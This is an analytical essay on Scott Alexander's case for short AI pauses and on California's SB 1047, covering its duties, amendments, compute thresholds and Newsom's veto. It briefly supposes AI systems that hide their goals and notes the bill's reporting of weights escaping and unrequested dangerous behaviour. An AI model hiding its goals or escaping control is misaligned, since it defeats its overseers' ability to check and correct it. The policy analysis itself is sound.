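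That decision depends partly on why one wants to stay ahead of China. Stein-Perlman told Alexander that he worried less about Chinese values or careless Chinese labs than about the number of leading labs. He thought a few labs on friendly terms could coordinate better and avoid racing near the end, so he wanted them all in the West, ideally in the United States. By this reasoning, a pause that lets any new competitor catch up does some harm, even if the competitor is careful.

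Finally, Alexander thought a lot depended on whether better models would make alignment research easier. He had asked only a handful of alignment researchers, who said they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4, and he wanted to see broader surveys. If they were right, labs could have paused in 2023 and researchers would still have had enough to study. But that would also weaken the main reason for a surgical pause, which was to wait for better models. Belrose, who was dismissive of the theory written before GPT-3, blamed Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for some of its dead ends. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, replied that Bostrom had got some things right and had described something like the direction alignment research later took.

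Later research gives some support to the people Alexander asked. Almost two years after GPT-4 came out, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered the odd effects of training on insecure code, using models that included GPT-4o, which is of the same generation. Researchers evidently still had more to learn from such models, though this doesn't show whether they would have learned faster from a stronger one.

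### How does a 20% risk compare with a 50% one?

The most unusual part of Alexander's reasoning is his belief that a world without advanced AI would also be in serious danger. He thought humanity would most likely kill itself off with synthetic biology. If it didn't, he expected economic stagnation, rising totalitarianism, mob rule, falling birth rates and what he saw as genetic decline to impoverish the world and damage its institutions. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that without AI "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century at 50% or more.

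He thought short, carefully designed pauses might make AI much safer without adding much to the other risks, so he didn't think he had to support faster AI development just because 20% is smaller than 50%. He gave no figures for either effect, but his two percentages allow a rough calculation.

The 50% is the risk of going without AI for a hundred years, so a short pause should involve only a small part of it. Suppose the danger is the same every year. A yearly risk of about 0.7% then adds up to 50% over a century, because 0.993 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.5. Suppose also that a pause delays dangerous AI by exactly its own length, and that AI puts an end to the other dangers if it goes well. (Alexander did expect technology to "flip the gameboard" before the slower problems became critical.)

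Without a pause, the chance of a good outcome is 80%. With a pause, people have to survive the wait and then survive AI, so the chance is

0.993^years × (1 − AI risk after the pause).

A pause is worthwhile if the chance of getting through it, multiplied by the chance that AI then goes well, is more than 0.8. The chance of getting through five years is about 96.6%, so a five-year pause must cut the AI risk from 20% to about 17% (0.8 divided by 0.966 is about 0.83). The chance of getting through thirty years is only about 81%, so a thirty-year pause must cut the risk to about 1.5%. A pause longer than about 32 years isn't worthwhile even if it makes AI perfectly safe.

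| Length of the delay | Chance of ruin during the delay, if the danger is constant | AI risk must fall from 20% to | The same, if the danger grows over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.3% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| 5 years | 3.4% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 14.3% | 17.5% |
| 20 years | 12.9% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| 30 years | 18.8% | 1.5% | 8.6% |

The last column is closer to what Alexander believed. He wrote that he didn't spend much time worrying about these other dangers, because they would take a few generations to reach a crisis. Assuming the same danger every year therefore overstates the near-term risk. The last column assumes that the danger starts at zero in 2023 and rises in a straight line, still adding up to 50% by 2123. It also assumes that the delay begins in 2040. A thirty-year pause then looks much less hopeless, though it would still have to remove more than half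 of the AI risk. If AI arrived before 2040, a pause would fall in safer years and add less risk from these other dangers.

The calculation also treats the two percentages as measuring the same kind of disaster, but Alexander's 50% includes decline short of extinction. Venezuela's economy collapsed, but the country still exists and could recover. Suppose extinction accounts for only 20 of the 50 percentage points, and someone cares only about extinction. With a constant yearly danger, a thirty-year pause would then be worthwhile if it cut the AI risk to about 14%. But decline might matter a lot if it left people permanently unable to build advanced technology, which Alexander also thought possible.

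His 50% also depends on what people do during the pause. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to the 2022 post, asks whether building a general AI is really the best way to cure diseases or get abundant energy, or whether people should work on each problem directly. The same question applies to the dangers on Alexander's list. If governments used a pause to improve protection against engineered viruses, for example, each year of the pause would carry less risk. Alexander thought genetic enhancement was the only other technology that could change the situation as much as AI, and that governments were even more likely to ban it.

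On these numbers, his preference for short pauses is reasonable. A five-year pause has to remove only about a seventh of the AI risk if the other dangers are constant, and about a twentieth if they grow. But he never said how much of the risk he thought five years of research would remove, which is what his critics disputed. If Belrose was right that a pause makes AI more dangerous, even a six-month pause would be too long.

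### Could a pause last too long?

Alexander took some comfort from the belief that no pause could last very long. An online tool that predicts when the "singularity" will arrive, the point at which AI transforms the world, gave him a date of 2040. When he drastically changed the settings to deprive everyone of computing power, the latest date he could get was 2070.

He wrote that this reassured him somewhat, but not completely. If the other dangers are constant, a thirty-year delay brings a 19% chance of ruin, almost as high as the AI risk he started with. His reassurance therefore depends heavily on his expectation that the other dangers will build up slowly. The 2070 date also came from a single tool, and he didn't list the settings he had changed.

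Alexander was also not certain that a pause would end. Barnett had concluded that a permanent pause would probably require a global police state. Alexander replied that California had effectively banned building houses, and that people a hundred years earlier would have thought this impossible without a "hypercompetent police state".

Barnett objected to the history. American zoning goes back to a 1926 Supreme Court ruling that allowed governments to restrict what people built on their own land. Many people at the time, including the plaintiffs, feared roughly what later happened. They would have called zoning an intrusive expansion of government power, and Barnett thought they would have been right. He also pointed out that a ban on AI, unlike a ban on housing, can't have exceptions. An apartment building in Switzerland doesn't undermine a California housing ban, but a dangerous AI trained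 there would defeat the purpose of an American AI ban.

Barnett also thought Alexander was inconsistent to take rising totalitarianism seriously as a danger of a world without AI while dismissing the idea that governments might clumsily ban AI worldwide and do great harm. Alexander's position is partly defensible, because many countries could become more authoritarian without agreeing on anything, and rival dictatorships might well race each other to build AI. Still, he had called fears of world dictatorship "silly" because he thought ordinary people wouldn't accept the restrictions, and their objections would count for less in a more totalitarian world.

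Alexander distinguished between what governments can legally do and what anyone expects them to do. The United States could legally tax the middle class at 99%, but most people would be surprised if it did. He was struck by how easily governments can stop something without trying, just by making it annoying. Based on the details of AI, he didn't expect this to produce a pause of several decades, but people have been wrong about such things so often that he had to say "maybe". Regulation might slow chips and training methods so much that civilisation would lose the ability to advance at all before AI became possible on a laptop. He thought something like this was more likely than a global police state, unless an AI did something so alarming that every government overreacted.

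Barnett was right about the exceptions if the aim is to prevent AI forever. But a gradual slowdown doesn't need a perfect ban. If the few countries with the best labs and chip factories all made AI development slow and expensive, the rest of the world might take decades to catch up.

This "maybe" matters for Alexander's own verdict. Suppose a five-year pause would cut the AI risk to 15% but might become permanent, which would leave people with his 50% chance of getting through the century. If the other dangers are constant from year to year, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of permanence is below about 7%. If the pause would cut the AI risk to 10%, the limit is about 19%.

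The problem is worst for a regulatory pause. Earlier in the same post, Alexander had told readers who feared for the world that they should perhaps accept as much obstruction of AI as San Francisco imposes on housing. An AI agency that obstructive might cause the long delay that he thought would end in collapse. Unless the agency eventually approves some advanced AI, he can't consistently call extreme caution tolerable and also consider it likely to end in ruin. A surgical pause has less of this problem because it is supposed to end before rivals catch up.

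### What if alignment never succeeds?

Elmore thought Alexander needed to consider this possibility, especially because he expected civilisation to decline without AI. Alexander published a reply to Barnett's email but not to hers.

As her question shows, the calculation above assumes that waiting can make AI safer. If nobody can ever align a superintelligence, and an unaligned one would kill everyone, then building one means certain death, while not building one means a century with roughly even odds. Even someone who shared Alexander's gloomy view of the future should then refuse to build one.

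Of course, nobody knows whether alignment is possible. But suppose Alexander's 20% is the chance that it isn't. Suppose also that a five-year pause doesn't help anyone align AI, but does reveal whether they can. If they can, they go ahead after the pause. If they can't, they never build it and take their chances with the other dangers. With the constant yearly danger, this gives about an 87% chance of a good outcome over the first century, compared with 80% without a pause. A pause could therefore be worth having even if it did nothing to make AI safer. (Research would have to give a reliable answer, which would be difficult if AIs could hide their goals.)

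However, this only works if people can keep refusing to build the unaligned AI, and Alexander expected any ban to fail eventually. If someone builds it within the century, the chance of a good outcome falls to about 77%, slightly less than with no pause. So his disagreement with Elmore depends largely on how long governments could enforce a ban. He returned to enforcement in 2026, when he defended Plan A.

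The calculation also leaves out the value of the extra years themselves, which mattered to Elmore. If AI is going to kill everyone, a delay from 2040 to 2070 gives the people alive in 2040 up to thirty more years, most of adult life for many of them.

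## What would SB 1047 have required, and how well did the blog explain it?

Alexander published his explainer of SB 1047 around the start of May 2024. A reader commenting under the post referred to the Supreme Court's 25 April hearing on Donald Trump's immunity as recent. Legislators had amended the bill four times when the post appeared. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions, from the one Wiener introduced in February to the one that reached the governor in September.

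Alexander's quotations match the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as it stood on 16 April. He also relied on a summary that Mowshowitz had written for the magazine *Asterisk*. The text that the Legislature passed at the end of August was quite different, including in some clauses that Alexander had defended or complained about.

### From a training run to a release

A hypothetical company, Larkspur, plans to spend $150 million on computing power to train a model above the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and then publish the weights. Under the April text, it would first have considered whether it could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the other duties. To qualify, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A developer could do this before training if the new model would score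 lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that was plainly harmless or already exempt. Larkspur wants to build the most capable model in the world, so it couldn't claim the exemption yet.

A hazardous capability meant the ability to help cause any of four kinds of critical harm, in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
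- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by an AI that acts on its own and does something that would be a crime for a human
- other threats of comparable severity

Before training began, Larkspur had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It needed a way to shut the model down quickly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. It had to send a copy to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. If Larkspur rented its computers, their owner had to record who it was, how it paid and what it planned to use the computers for.

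After training, Larkspur had to test the model. The tests had to account for outside experts fine-tuning it to bring out its dangerous abilities. If even these experts couldn't get dangerous help from it, Larkspur could claim the exemption, certify the results to the state and publish the weights.

Now suppose the model refuses to help with a biological weapon, but a copy the experts fine-tuned gives useful instructions. If Larkspur kept the weights private, it could probably satisfy the bill by training the model to refuse, monitoring users and restricting fine-tuning. But if it published the weights, anyone could repeat what the experts did. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained that somebody could use it, or a modified copy, to cause critical harm, so Larkspur probably couldn't have published these weights.

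Unless the model was exempt, a senior officer had to certify each year that the company was complying. Larkspur also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning about them. These included the theft or escape of the weights, and dangerous behaviour that no user had asked for.

Alexander reduced all this to security, shutdown and testing. This is a fair summary of the main duties, but it leaves out incident reporting. He also listed only the first three kinds of critical harm and told readers that the bill was "just about nukes and hacking the power grid". The fourth kind is vaguer, and readers worried that California would stretch the law might have wanted to know about it. The harm would still have to be comparable to mass casualties or $500 million of damage, which would be hard to claim for an offensive image. He never named the exemption, though he relied on it when he wrote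 that a company could open-source an AI that was too dumb to make nuclear weapons.

The table shows how the duties changed between the version he read and the one that passed.

| | Text of 16 April | Text as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models that tests show to be harmless | Exempt from most duties | No exemption |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
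| If an unreasonable risk remains | No commercial, public or widespread use | No use at all, except for training, evaluation or complying with the law |
| Official safety guidance | Developers must follow it | Developers must consider it |
| Annual report | Certified under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division | Signed statement, to the Attorney General |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |
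| Safety protocol | Copy to the state | Redacted copy published, full copy to the Attorney General on request |

Legislators weakened the bill in some ways and made it stricter in others, for example by banning the use of dangerous models. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the bill didn't mention private use, so it wasn't clear how it would affect companies that kept their models in-house. Under the final text, Larkspur couldn't have used a dangerous model even on its own projects. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), analysts for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also noted that the earlier bill told developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models. Based on a dictionary definition of the word, they concluded that a developer might only have to try its best, and they proposed a clear prohibition instead.

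### Did the shutdown rule ban open-weight models?

The most common complaint that Alexander called "dumb" was that the bill would ban open-source AI. Critics reasoned that the bill required a company to be able to shut down its model, and that this is impossible once strangers have downloaded it. He replied that the requirement applied only to copies the company still held.

The April text was less clear. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill's definition of "person" began with "an individual", so it covered a hobbyist with a downloaded copy as well as a corporation. Alexander said in a footnote that the bill defined the word to mean a corporation. He admitted that the clause was a little ambiguous, and reported that *Asterisk* had asked Wiener's office, which confirmed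 the narrower meaning.

The California Legislature needed several attempts to put that meaning into the bill. Its 5 June version limited the duty to the original developer and to companies that run large computing clusters, and added an exception for models released under a general licence. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exception was needlessly hard to interpret. The privacy committee then proposed a simpler definition and assured open-source developers that their downloads wouldn't contain an "immutable kill switch". In the final text, a shutdown applies only to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

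Alexander was right about the bill's intent, and the final text supports his reading. But he was too hard on the people who read it differently. He told readers that many critics were "just outright lying about" the bill, or at least heavily misrepresenting it, and that anyone could easily confirm this by reading the text. Someone who read the text carefully in April could honestly have worried about the shutdown rule.

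He also made the open-source objection too easy to answer by treating it as only about the shutdown rule. In the final bill, the duties to protect a model from hackers, shut it down and report incidents are limited to copies that the developer controls, but the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards covers derivatives in general, including those on other people's computers. This is why many opponents still thought the bill was bad for open-weight models after legislators corrected the shutdown clause.

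### Small developers, costs and perjury

Alexander also rejected the fear that the bill would make it too expensive for individuals and start-ups to tinker with open models. He wrote that if Facebook trained a huge new model, it would have to test the model before releasing it, and everyone else could then retrain it however they liked. The April text largely supports him, since it put most of the duties on the developer of the original model. But it also required that developer to set "reasonable requirements" for people who built derivatives, which might have meant stricter licences.

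A bigger gap in his answer was the clause that covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The clause had no minimum cost, so as training methods improved, a small company could have matched that performance for much less money and become subject to the same duties as Google. On 5 June, legislators deleted the clause and added a condition that the computing power cost over $100 million. After that, Alexander's claim about small developers was clearly true. The privacy committee later noted that only new legislation could change the $100 million condition.

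Alexander was also right to doubt that the bill would make training unaffordable, though his figure is only a guess. A model at the level of GPT-5 costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and he thought safety tests would probably add less than 1%. If Larkspur spent $150 million on a model, 1% would be $1.5 million, enough to employ a few testers for a year. But his estimate left out the work of defending the model against foreign spies, which might cost much more, and the yearly audit added in the final bill. Still, any company that spends $150 million on a model already has good reason to guard it from thieves. Alexander noted that all the big companies except Meta already did this kind of testing, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched what developers claimed to be doing. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten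 estimated that compliance would take one or two extra employees at OpenAI, or perhaps none.

The last objection Alexander dismissed was about perjury. Developers would have had to certify some of their statements under penalty of perjury, and critics imagined engineers going to prison for a mistake about a model. Alexander answered that perjury means deliberate lying. As a doctor, he signs medical leave forms under the same threat, and he doesn't go to jail when a diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

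The bill supported Scott Alexander's argument more directly than he mentioned. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption before training, but did so in good faith, still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements. But he went too far in calling this the "honor system", because a developer that ignored a danger already identified by another company or a standards body lost the exemption and could then face civil penalties. In August, legislators replaced the certificate signed under penalty of perjury with an ordinary signed statement, although the criticism of the certificate had mostly been wrong.

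### The objections he took seriously

Alexander treated another group of objections as reasonable, even where he thought he had an answer. Legislators changed the bill in response to nearly all of them.

Jessica Taylor argued that nobody can prove that an AI is safe. Alexander agreed about literal proof, but gave Mowshowitz's answer that the bill asked only for "reasonable assurance". He took this to mean that a developer would have to complete an accepted set of checks, probably the tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already running or the ones that METR recommends. He thought this was especially likely because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance developers would have to follow, had just put one of METR's founders in charge of AI safety.

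The April text used "reasonable assurance" for the safety protocol as a whole. But it used "reasonably exclude the possibility", which sounds considerably stricter, for the exemption and for the test results that the protocol had to specify, so Mowshowitz's answer covered only part of the problem. The June version used "reasonable assurance" in all these places and specified that this didn't mean full or practical certainty. In August, legislators changed the standard again, this time to "reasonable care", which courts already apply in ordinary negligence cases.

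One commenter doubted that anyone could develop AI and meet even that standard. American judges sometimes decide whether a precaution was necessary with the Learned Hand formula, named after the judge who wrote it. A person must take a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. The commenter supposed that AI had a 10% chance of destroying everything and valued the loss at $100 trillion. Every precaution that cost less than $10 trillion would then be compulsory, so all AI development would be negligent.

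This uses the wrong probability. P has to be the amount by which a particular precaution reduces the risk, and no single precaution removes all of the danger from AI. For example, Larkspur would have to run an extra round of tests costing less than $5 million if the tests would lower the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one percentage point. A court could do this sort of calculation, though nobody could be very confident about the one percentage point.

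**Someone other than the developer could make a safe model dangerous.** Alexander thought third parties could change a model's character but not its basic intelligence, so a model too stupid to design a weapon would stay that way unless someone spent tens of millions of dollars to continue training it. In that case, the original developer might be responsible for abilities it had never created, and would have to trust a judge to say "no, that's stupid". He wanted the law to rule out this liability.

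He had read the bill correctly. Under the April version, every modified copy was a derivative, however much training went into it. The June version excluded copies fine-tuned with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original model. The final bill replaced that percentage with a fixed threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of over $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on a developer's duties.

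This fixed his complaint but left a problem that he had mentioned only in passing. The privacy committee noted that OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or short pieces of text), while OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000, or 65 million times fewer, begins to change a model's behaviour. A developer would therefore have to anticipate the effects of fine-tuning far too small to make somebody else responsible, and the committee wasn't sure this was possible. Read literally, the final wording counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap fine-tuning that worried the committee. This was probably a drafting error, and the bill still required developers to test for the risks of later modifications.

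The April bill would have barred developers from starting to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. But a developer can't judge a model before it exists. Alexander thought this rule made less sense than the others. He wondered whether it was just a general excuse to get angry at a company if something bad happened, and he agreed that it needed clarifying.

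The Chamber of Commerce had a stronger version of this objection. It described a "perpetual catch-22", in which a developer had to test a model to find out whether it was exempt, but couldn't train the model until it had found out. This was mistaken, because claiming the exemption early was optional, and a developer without one could train its model if it met the other requirements. But one of those requirements was the rule that Alexander disliked. The privacy committee's June amendments removed the rule and the exemption. Under the final text, developers still had to take reasonable care before training to avoid producing a dangerous model, but they were prohibited outright only from using or releasing one.

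The April bill also covered models that performed as well as those above its compute threshold, but it didn't specify how to judge their performance. Alexander expected state officials to give guidance and judges to use common sense. He thought this was probably the only workable approach, because any particular benchmark would be too easy to fake. A month later, legislators deleted the clause. This made the bill easier to follow, but a very efficient model could now be left out even if it was as dangerous as a covered one.

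**The numbers will become outdated.** Alexander thought this might be a problem in thirty years, when academics and small start-ups could afford 10^26 FLOP. He hoped lawmakers would update the number, as California had done with its minimum wage, which was once 15 cents an hour. But a reader pointed out that banks have had to report transactions of $10,000 since 1970, and that figure has never risen with inflation.

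Thirty years was too optimistic. If computing power gets 16 times cheaper in ten years, as Belrose assumed in the debate on pausing, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $6 million by then. The June and August changes dealt with this by having a state agency update the compute threshold every year from 2027, and by exempting any model that cost less than $100 million to train, whatever threshold the agency set.

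**What counts as an AI cyberattack?** Alexander gave the example of a criminal who asks GPT-4 for a well-written email, uses it to trick someone into revealing a password, and then blows up a power plant. He agreed that the bill should make clear whether this counted as an AI cyberattack, but doubted that any law could be as precise as programmers would like. The final text probably would not have covered his example. It covers an attack only if the model carries it out or gives "precise instructions" for it, and it excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

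This last exclusion replaced the earlier condition that a harm must be much harder to cause without the model. The privacy committee had noticed that, under the earlier wording, the maker of an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree could argue that the bill didn't apply, because the maker could just as easily have used a knife.

### Would it have ended open releases anyway?

Alexander conceded to defenders of open-weight AI that the bill would eventually stop companies from releasing their most advanced models openly. He wrote that AIs will someday be able to make nuclear weapons or carry out $500 million cyberattacks. Their developers would then have to guarantee that the models would always refuse to do this, which they can't do for open weights unless someone invents a way around the problem.

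His reaction was "Sounds . . . good?" He doubted that even the strongest opponents of AI safety wanted a provably dangerous model to be available to everyone. He also thought open releases might become possible again later, because an older model might no longer be able to bring down the grid if the power company had much better AI to defend itself. This is consistent with the bill, which focused on the harm a model could cause rather than its intelligence.

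Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047 since the text first came out, thought Alexander's "someday" was the main problem. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models". He admitted that if AI became that dangerous and companies released it openly anyway, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with it. But he didn't think this had happened, and he wanted lawmakers to respond to known facts instead of guesses about an unpredictable technology. Alexander largely agreed with him about what the bill would do to dangerous open models, but thought it was better to have the rule in place before a model could help build a weapon.

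Ball's second argument, which Alexander doesn't answer in his explainer, was that the bill could discourage companies from releasing safe models. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent "unreasonable risk", but there were no accepted standards for testing AI, so they wouldn't know whether they had done enough until a court ruled. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, had made the same complaint in a letter to lawmakers. Ball added that developers would have to write to the Attorney General every year about how their safety plans might fail. A company with an open model would in effect have to admit in writing that it was less secure than a closed one, and he expected someone to use the letter against the company.

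Some of Alexander's readers had predicted this in the spring. One imagined a company's lawyers reading the bill and seeing that its meaning depended on how future judges would interpret "reasonable". The lawyers would then block an open release, because even a lawsuit the company won might be disastrous. Another reader mentioned a dispute over the free operating system Linux that took 18 years to resolve. Larkspur would earn little directly from free downloads of its model, so a small chance of an expensive lawsuit might change its mind.

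This is the strongest objection to the bill, because it doesn't depend on misreading the text. Alexander would presumably answer that developers could rely on the tests they were already running. The final bill partly supports this, since it would have required courts to compare a company's safety protocol with those of similar developers. But Ball had wanted the quality of the protocol to settle the matter, or nearly so, and the legislature made it only one of several considerations. A company that followed the best practice in its industry would have had a good defence but no guarantee of winning.

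Some of Ball's other points are weaker. He wrote that critical harm included giving precise instructions for a cyberattack, and that users could trick nearly every existing model into doing this. But under the bill, the attack itself had to cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage. He also worried that developers would have to give California classified information about weapons tests. The bill did entitle the Attorney General to see the full safety protocol, but its requirements didn't apply where federal law overrode them or where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

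He was more convincing when he predicted that official guidelines would become rules in practice. The final bill only required developers to consider such guidance, but few companies would want to explain to a jury why they had ignored it. Alexander had a similar concern. He had just reviewed a book by Richard Hanania, who argued that courts gradually stretched the Civil Rights Act far beyond what anyone had intended, and he admitted that the same bill "could be excellent or terrible" depending on who interpreted it. He supported SB 1047 anyway, because he thought it was better written than most laws and because medicines and aircraft already had to meet vaguer rules.

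### Three bets

At the end of the explainer, Alexander offered to bet with anyone who disagreed with him. He predicted that if the bill passed:

- no big AI company would leave California
- Meta would not stop open-sourcing its models in the near term, meaning before they could make nuclear weapons or hack the power grid
- AI companies would not report spending a large percentage of their budgets on compliance, far beyond what they already spent

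The bets were a good way to test his rebuttals, especially the one about Meta. If the critics were right about cautious lawyers, Meta would have stopped releasing its weights well before its models became dangerous. Anyone who accepted would have needed to agree on more exact terms, such as what percentage counted as large and who would decide whether a model could hack the power grid.

The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it, so none of the three predictions could be tested. Companies have since moved offices, changed their minds about open weights and spent money on safety for many other reasons, but these decisions can't settle the bets because none were made under SB 1047.

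## Which AI models should a law cover, and who answers for the harm they do?

In SB 1047, California's legislators used training compute to decide which models to regulate, and they put most of the duties on the companies that train them. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it ignored small models. Ball mostly objected to making developers pay for what other people do with their software. Alexander defended the bill on both points. The laws that California and New York have passed since then keep the compute threshold but leave out most of the liability.

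### The line at 10^26

Wiener's threshold of 10^26 FLOP had appeared earlier in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which told companies to report any model trained with more computation than that to the Secretary of Commerce. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Foley & Lardner estimated that a model of that size cost about $100 million to train in 2024. No experiment had shown that models become dangerous at that size. The threshold was convenient because it was just above the largest models of the time, so a law could apply to the next generation without affecting anyone else. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that GPT-4 fell below the threshold and that GPT-5 would probably be above it.

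The early clause covering models that did equally well on common benchmarks closed an obvious loophole, because a company might otherwise build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute.

In Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, Ball pointed out that this clause could also catch people who build open-weight models, because they compete mainly on efficiency. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was the best available in 2022. By early 2024, much smaller open models that matched or beat it were coming out almost every week. If this continued, start-ups would soon come under a law that safety advocates had defended as applying only to giants. Another clause covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability", which the bill didn't define. Ball thought this might just be sloppy drafting, but that the clause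 could cover every general-purpose model.

In June, legislators replaced the benchmark clause with the $100 million condition. Under the California Legislature's final text, developers would have estimated the cost using the average price of cloud computing when training began, so a company that owned its chips couldn't have avoided the law by counting only its electricity bill. But a start-up that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP for $80 million would have been exempt.

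This settled an argument between Ball and one of his readers. The reader worked for a small AI company in California and worried about rules that entrench big companies, but he thought anyone who could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could also hire a compliance team. Ball replied in the comments on Hyperdimensional that such models wouldn't cost hundreds of millions for long. With the $100 million condition, the law would stop covering developers once their costs fell below that amount.

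### Two ways for a number to age

As chips get cheaper, start-ups and universities can train models that exceed a fixed compute threshold, and the $100 million condition exempts those models. But as training methods improve, developers can build dangerous models with too little compute to reach the threshold, and the condition exempts even more of them.

Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r every year. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2024 then needs

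10^26 / r^t

after t years. If r is 3, the requirement falls to 10^25 after about 2.1 years. If r is 6, this takes about 1.3 years. The table also shows the cost of the training run, using the 2024 price of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP.

| Years after 2024 | Compute needed, falling 3 times a year | Cost | Compute needed, falling 6 times a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $33 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | $17 million |
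| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $11 million | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.8 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $3.7 million | 4.6 × 10^23 | $460,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | $410,000 | 1.3 × 10^22 | $13,000 |

The slower rate is close to the usual estimates. Barnett's figure for computer vision, a halving every nine months, comes to a factor of about 2.5 a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language models halves about every eight months, or a factor of nearly 3 a year. Its range was five to fourteen months, so a factor of 6 a year is slightly beyond the fast end. Nobody knows whether either rate would last for five years, and the bottom row may well be far off.

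Epoch AI estimated that the training compute used by the biggest companies grows 4 to 5 times a year, and that xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But a better model doesn't always take more compute. Epoch AI also thought that OpenAI had used less to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, so it is hard to say whether Alexander was right that GPT-5 would cross the threshold.

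Alexander considered and rejected a threshold that rises automatically. He supposed that all models below 10^26 FLOP are safe and that models become unsafe at some higher level, such as 10^30. A threshold that rose with compute would eventually pass 10^30 and exempt the unsafe models. He preferred a fixed threshold that legislators could raise once they had learned that, for example, models of 10^28 FLOP were harmless.

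His worry was reasonable, because a threshold that kept pace with the biggest companies would rise from 10^26 to 10^30 in about six years. But he treated 10^30 as a fixed property of dangerous AI, and better training methods would lower it. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, training a model with the abilities of a 10^30 model will take only 10^26 after a little more than eight years. From then on, a threshold fixed at 10^26 would exempt it too.

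The $100 million condition that legislators added in June would have shortened this period, because $100 million buys more computing power each year. The condition therefore works like the rising line that Alexander had warned about. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as Belrose assumed, and training methods improve at the slower rate in the table, then after a little under seven years a company could train the dangerous model for less than $100 million. State officials could have lowered the compute line by then, and the bill required them to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as dangerous. But they could not have lowered the $100 million, which changed only with inflation.

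These dates come from a made-up danger level and two guesses about progress. They also leave out Alexander's point that defenders will have better AI in seven years too, so an ability frightening today might be manageable by then. Still, a fixed number in a law can exempt dangerous models even if no one increases it.

### Did anyone share Newsom's worry about small models?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. He argued that regulating only the most expensive models might give people a false sense of security. He presented the choice as whether to regulate systems based on their cost and compute or their actual risks.

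Alexander didn't believe Newsom. After the veto, he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he wasn't sure "a single person in the world" held this opinion. Opponents had feared that the bill would crush innovation by regulating small, harmless models, and supporters had gladly guaranteed that it wouldn't. Alexander thought nobody wanted to reject the bill because it did too little about small models. Mowshowitz was just as surprised. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he put the sentence about smaller models in bold and told his readers to read it again.

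In that sentence, Newsom states a belief, that smaller models can also be dangerous, and gives a reason for rejecting the bill. Many people shared the belief. Biden's executive order had a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a model trained only on biology might still help someone design a pathogen. Wiener's first draft covered cheaper models if they performed well enough. Even the final bill protected employees who reported a dangerous model too small for the rest of the law to cover.

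Alexander had a stronger case when he said that "zero" people had opposed the bill for Newsom's stated reason, that it ignored small models. Ball, for example, had attacked the first draft for covering too many of them. Legislators removed the clause he attacked, which had come closest to meeting Newsom's objection, less than four months before Newsom made it. Alexander's only evidence was his knowledge of the campaign, so "zero" may be an exaggeration. But he could reasonably expect that somebody would have noticed a group opposing the bill for this reason during seven months of argument.

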